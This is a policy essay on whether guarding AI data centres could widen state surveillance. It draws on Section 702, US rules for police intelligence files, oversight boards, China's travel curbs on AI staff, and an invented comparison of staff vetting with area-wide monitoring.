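Searching existing records takes very little effort, so whoever holds them strongly influences how far their use spreads. Agencies collected messages under Section 702 to learn about foreigners. The FBI has admitted improperly searching those messages for people involved in the January 2021 Capitol riot and people arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

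The Privacy Act of 1974 is supposed to limit such reuse in the federal government, but it lets an agency share records for any "routine use" it has announced and considers compatible with the original purpose. The Act doesn't cover companies or state and local police, who run most fusion centres. Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, argues that it needs wider coverage and independent oversight.

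Leaving records with companies is safer only if the companies don't sell them. In a report declassified in 2023, advisers to the director of national intelligence described how agencies bought sensitive personal data on the open market. If a data-centre operator sold its camera records, police could get around a law against collecting those records by buying them.

### The American rule on intelligence files

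A federal regulation, 28 CFR Part 23, is meant to prevent misuse before a file exists. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operating principles* (2012) allows a police intelligence project to keep information about an individual "only if there is reasonable suspicion" of involvement in crime. An officer must base that suspicion on facts, not a hunch. The regulation also bars files on political or religious views unless they relate directly to a crime, and projects must delete a file after five years unless someone confirms that it still qualifies. Under these rules, police could not open a file on a resident for speaking against a data centre.

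The rule has several gaps:

- It covers only systems that several jurisdictions share and that receive money under a 1968 crime-control law, as the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *A Guide to Criminal Intelligence Policies* (2015) explains. A police department's own notes can fall outside it, as can a company's files.
- People who are not under suspicion can appear in someone else's file. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Criminal Intelligence Sharing Systems; Policy Clarification* (1999) allows this if they help to identify the suspect or are relevant to the suspect's crimes. The same exception covers organisations and places.
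- Analysts' working material is exempt if nobody stores or exchanges it, according to NCIRC's *1993 Revision and Commentary* (1993), published by a federal resource centre for police intelligence.
- The project that runs the database can leave the check for reasonable suspicion to the agency that submits the file, according to NCIRC's *System Data Fields to Assist in Complying With 28 CFR Part 23*. The people responsible for the database may then never see the evidence.

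Suspicious activity reports create a larger gap, because officials treat them as tips. The national standard for these reports requires only that behaviour be "reasonably indicative" of planning for terrorism. James Prigoff, the photographer whom counter-terrorism agents visited, and his fellow plaintiffs argued that the stricter test in Part 23 should apply, but the appeals court disagreed in 2019. A guard could therefore report a resident for photographing a data centre's generators, and the resident's name could circulate among agencies even if police had too little evidence to open an intelligence file on her. A bulletin that describes a movement without naming anyone, as the Philadelphia one apparently did, also avoids the Part 23 test.

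### Separating guards from intelligence officers

Security advice is less likely to expand into surveillance when the adviser works for a body without an intelligence role. Someone who advises a data centre on fences needs to know about vehicles and explosives, not the neighbours' opinions, and such a body is less likely to keep records of those opinions. Germany separated computer security from intelligence in 1991, when it turned a unit of its foreign intelligence service into a civilian security office. Britain combines intelligence with advice on physical protection. Its National Protective Security Authority, which advises on guards and insider threats, is part of MI5, the domestic intelligence service. This gives operators advice from people who know what foreign spies do, but it also gives MI5 regular contact with the operators.

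Events in Portland, Oregon, show how separation can fail. In 2020, after protesters had damaged statues and federal buildings, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sent officers to guard the city's federal courthouse. DHS's intelligence office told analysts they could collect information on threats to monuments and statues. The office then compiled background reports on arrested protesters and circulated reports on two journalists who had published its leaked documents. After The Washington Post revealed the reports on the journalists, DHS ordered the office to stop collecting information on reporters and removed its acting head.

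The Portland case is probably the closest American precedent for what critics fear around data centres, because an order to protect buildings led an intelligence office to watch protesters and reporters. The guards and the analysts worked for different offices, but the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could direct both. DHS could likewise direct both its intelligence office and CISA, the proposed lead agency for AI. A legal ban on the two sharing information about lawful protest would do more to prevent similar surveillance than keeping them as separate offices.

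### Whether powers expire

A sunset clause makes the supporters of a power find the votes to keep it. It works best when the power stops on the set date, as the rules for chemical plants did. Congress renewed Section 702 for 18 years before letting it lapse in June 2026, which shows that renewal can become routine but that a sunset clause can still end a power.

The approaching deadline gave critics leverage. Malay Mail's *What is Section 702?* (2026) reports that, in return for a 45-day extension in April, Senator Ron Wyden obtained a promise that the government would publish a secret court ruling on how agencies had used the power. The House passed a bill that would have required a lawyer's approval for targeted reviews of Americans' information and a written justification for each search, with up to five years in prison for deliberate misuse. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes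 stopgap plan* (2026) reports that the bill failed in the Senate because House Republicans had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency.

Renewal becomes routine because a lawmaker who votes against it may be blamed for the next attack. *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2026) calls the official warnings about a lapse scaremongering, since the government could still seek court orders to watch particular suspects. This is only partly convincing, because such orders need evidence about each person and so could not replace a programme with nearly 350,000 foreign targets a year.

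Supporters of a power can also choose when to hold the vote. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to restore Section 702 through the annual defence bill before a new Congress meets in January. Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports the power and is in line to lead the House Intelligence Committee, warned that "it's going to be a very different 702" if Congress waits.

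A power can also stay narrow without a sunset clause. The pathogen rules have no end date, and they still cover fewer than 10,000 people.

### Who can see what officials do

Inspectors with security clearances can find misuse without waiting for a leak. The best American evidence comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog whose members can read classified records. In January 2014 it reported finding no case in which bulk collection of telephone records had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. Congress ended the programme the following year. The board deserves only part of the credit, since Edward Snowden's leak had led to its inquiry.

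Access alone is not enough, though. The surveillance court had known about the telephone programme since 2006 and repeatedly approved it. Its judges heard only from the government, so nobody was responsible for arguing that the programme was unlawful or useless.

The board can now do little because it lacks a quorum. It should have five members and needs three to conduct oversight business. In January 2025, President Trump told its three Democrats to resign. He dismissed the two who refused, and the third was already due to leave, so Beth Williams, a Republican, became the only member. Without a quorum, the board can't open or close projects, though its staff can continue work it has already approved (The Record). The two dismissed members sued, and a judge reinstated them in May 2025. But the D.C. Circuit (2025) reasoned that the public suffers when a court wrongly shields officials from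 presidential oversight, even if their removal leaves a board without a quorum. Their case was still before that court in November 2026 (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*).

In April 2026 the board's staff issued a favourable report on Section 702. They found that the FBI had followed the newest search rules 98.5 per cent of the time, and worried that agents might now be searching too little. Nextgov quotes civil-liberties lawyers who dismissed the report as the work of one member. The figures may well be right, because the staff had access to the records, but a reader can't know whether a sceptical board would have reached the same conclusions.

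This matters for data centres. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the Justice Department has assured the board that it is keeping its promise to apply the 2024 expansion of Section 702 only to one secret type of company. A working board could investigate that assurance and publish its findings.

### Published counts

Publishing the number of people affected lets outsiders notice growth without learning any secrets. The FBI's searches for Americans' information in Section 702 data fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose by about a third to 7,413 in 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy describes a continuing dramatic fall from 2023 to 2025 and omits the 2024 figure. Readers can correct this only because the government publishes annual counts.

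But a count depends on what officials decide to include. FBI agents could use a menu to narrow search results to particular people, some of them American, and the bureau did not at first record this as a new search. It now does, after the Justice Department decided it should.

The government's first count of searches for Americans' data, for 2021, was up to 3.4 million. About 1.9 million of those concerned possible victims of foreign hackers who were attacking critical infrastructure. Many of these searches may have helped to warn people, so a large count can be misleading, but protecting infrastructure can still lead to a very large number of searches.

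A useful annual report on data centres would give how many people police named in threat reports about the sites, how many of them were named only because of speech or photography, and how many cases led to a charge. Publishing these totals would reveal almost nothing to attackers.

### Whether people can object

People under surveillance know facts that officials may have missed, and they have the strongest reason to point out mistakes. But they need to know about the surveillance and have somewhere to complain. For example, businesses near the Mexican border could challenge the Treasury's $200 cash-reporting order in court because they had received it.

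People under secret surveillance usually can't challenge it in court. In 2013 the Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss a challenge to Section 702 by lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups, because the challengers could not show that agencies were intercepting their messages or certainly would.

A right to object may help individuals without limiting the system's growth. A federal judge ruled in 2014 that Americans on the no-fly list had no adequate way to challenge their inclusion, and the government then agreed to tell them whether they were on it. Yet the wider terrorism watchlist nearly doubled in about six years, to roughly two million people by 2023. Most of them are foreigners who don't benefit from that change.

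### China, where the state already had control

In a state with strong courts and a free press, officials need a reason to start watching a new group, and protecting AI might give them one. Where officials can already restrict almost anyone, protecting AI is more likely to determine whom they restrict next.

Chinese agencies have begun to require top AI professionals at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before they travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report from May 2026. For years, Beijing had restricted travel by prominent academics, nuclear scientists and executives of state companies, and some private-sector engineers already had to report their trips. In March 2025, officials had only advised AI executives not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China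 reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.

In September 2026, The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. That month, China introduced separate exit-ban rules covering people deemed to endanger its industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The reports about AI staff and their families rely on anonymous sources, and it is unclear how many people need approval.

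The Chinese state also directs where the AI industry builds, which chips it uses and who owns its companies. A national plan from 2022 steers new data centres towards eight regional hubs. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30 per cent complete. The government ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore.

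Protecting AI helped decide who came under these controls, since preventing leaks is one of Beijing's stated goals. But it didn't create the travel system, the state's power over companies or the 2017 law that obliges citizens and organisations to assist the intelligence services. Officials also wanted to keep talented people from leaving and to build up Chinese chip makers. Even if AI had needed no protection, Beijing would probably have used many of the same powers for other reasons. China is therefore weak evidence that guarding AI turns a free country into a controlled one, though it is better evidence of how fast a protective measure can spread when no court or legislature can stop it.

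People with US security clearances must also report foreign travel, but they accepted this condition with the job and can end it by resigning. Chinese officials decide whose travel to restrict partly by how important a person is to the country, regardless of employer, so a researcher who resigns may still need permission to travel.

Surveillance can expand despite existing restraints on the state, and it can contract without them. Barez and colleagues list live facial recognition at protests in Britain and Australia, where courts reviewed the practice only months after police had begun to use it. China shut down its national Covid-19 travel-tracking app in December 2022, and the telephone companies said they would delete the data. Six months earlier, officials in Zhengzhou had used health codes to stop bank customers from travelling to a protest.

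### Two designs compared

Suppose a government is considering two programmes to protect AI infrastructure. The first vets the 3,000 employees at ten sites who can access model weights. The second has police analysts look for threats around every data centre in the country, among 20 million people in the surrounding areas and online. The figures are invented.

| Condition | Vetting staff at ten sites | Open-ended monitoring around every data centre |
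|---|---|---|
| Target | 3,000 employees | Anyone who lives near a site or talks about one |
| Threat | Theft or sabotage by an insider | Whatever analysts regard as a risk |
| Data | The employer holds it and can't reuse it | Many agencies hold it and search it for other purposes |
| Expiry | Checks end when the job does | No end date |
| Outside scrutiny | An inspector can visit all ten sites | Reports are spread across dozens of offices |
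| Right to object | Employees know about the checks and can appeal | Most people never find out |
| Prior restraint | Employment and privacy law already apply | Few laws stop police from reading public posts |

Suppose the vetted staff include one spy, the wider public includes ten future attackers, and both programmes use a screen that catches 90 per cent of dangerous people and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Vetting would flag about 31 people, each with roughly a 1 in 34 chance of being the spy. Monitoring would flag about 200,000, each with roughly a 1 in 22,000 chance of being an attacker. A security team can interview 31 employees and clear the innocent ones within weeks. No agency could do that for 200,000 people, so most would stay on file with the suspicion unresolved.

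Monitoring would also expand without any new decision, whenever analysts get better software or a controversy produces more posts, whereas vetting expands when a company hires more staff or the government adds a site, both of which are easy to see. Detectives, immigration officers and perhaps the companies themselves would also be interested in monitoring records, while few outsiders would want an engineer's old reference checks.

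Vetting can still be abused. Kerr-McGee asked its nuclear workers about union membership, and officials can use clearances to punish critics. Vetting also can't stop a bomber from outside, so a government can't rely on it alone. But it could make the monitoring of outsiders much narrower. Police could act on specific threats, as the FBI did when a member of the public reported Seth Pendley's plan to bomb an Amazon data centre. They could record a name only with reasonable suspicion, delete unproven tips within months, and publish how many people they had recorded.

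The limits in the table's first column also depend on somebody enforcing them. China's travel rules for AI staff at first resembled the vetting programme, since they applied to selected people with valuable knowledge. By September the rules also covered the spouses and children of some of those people.
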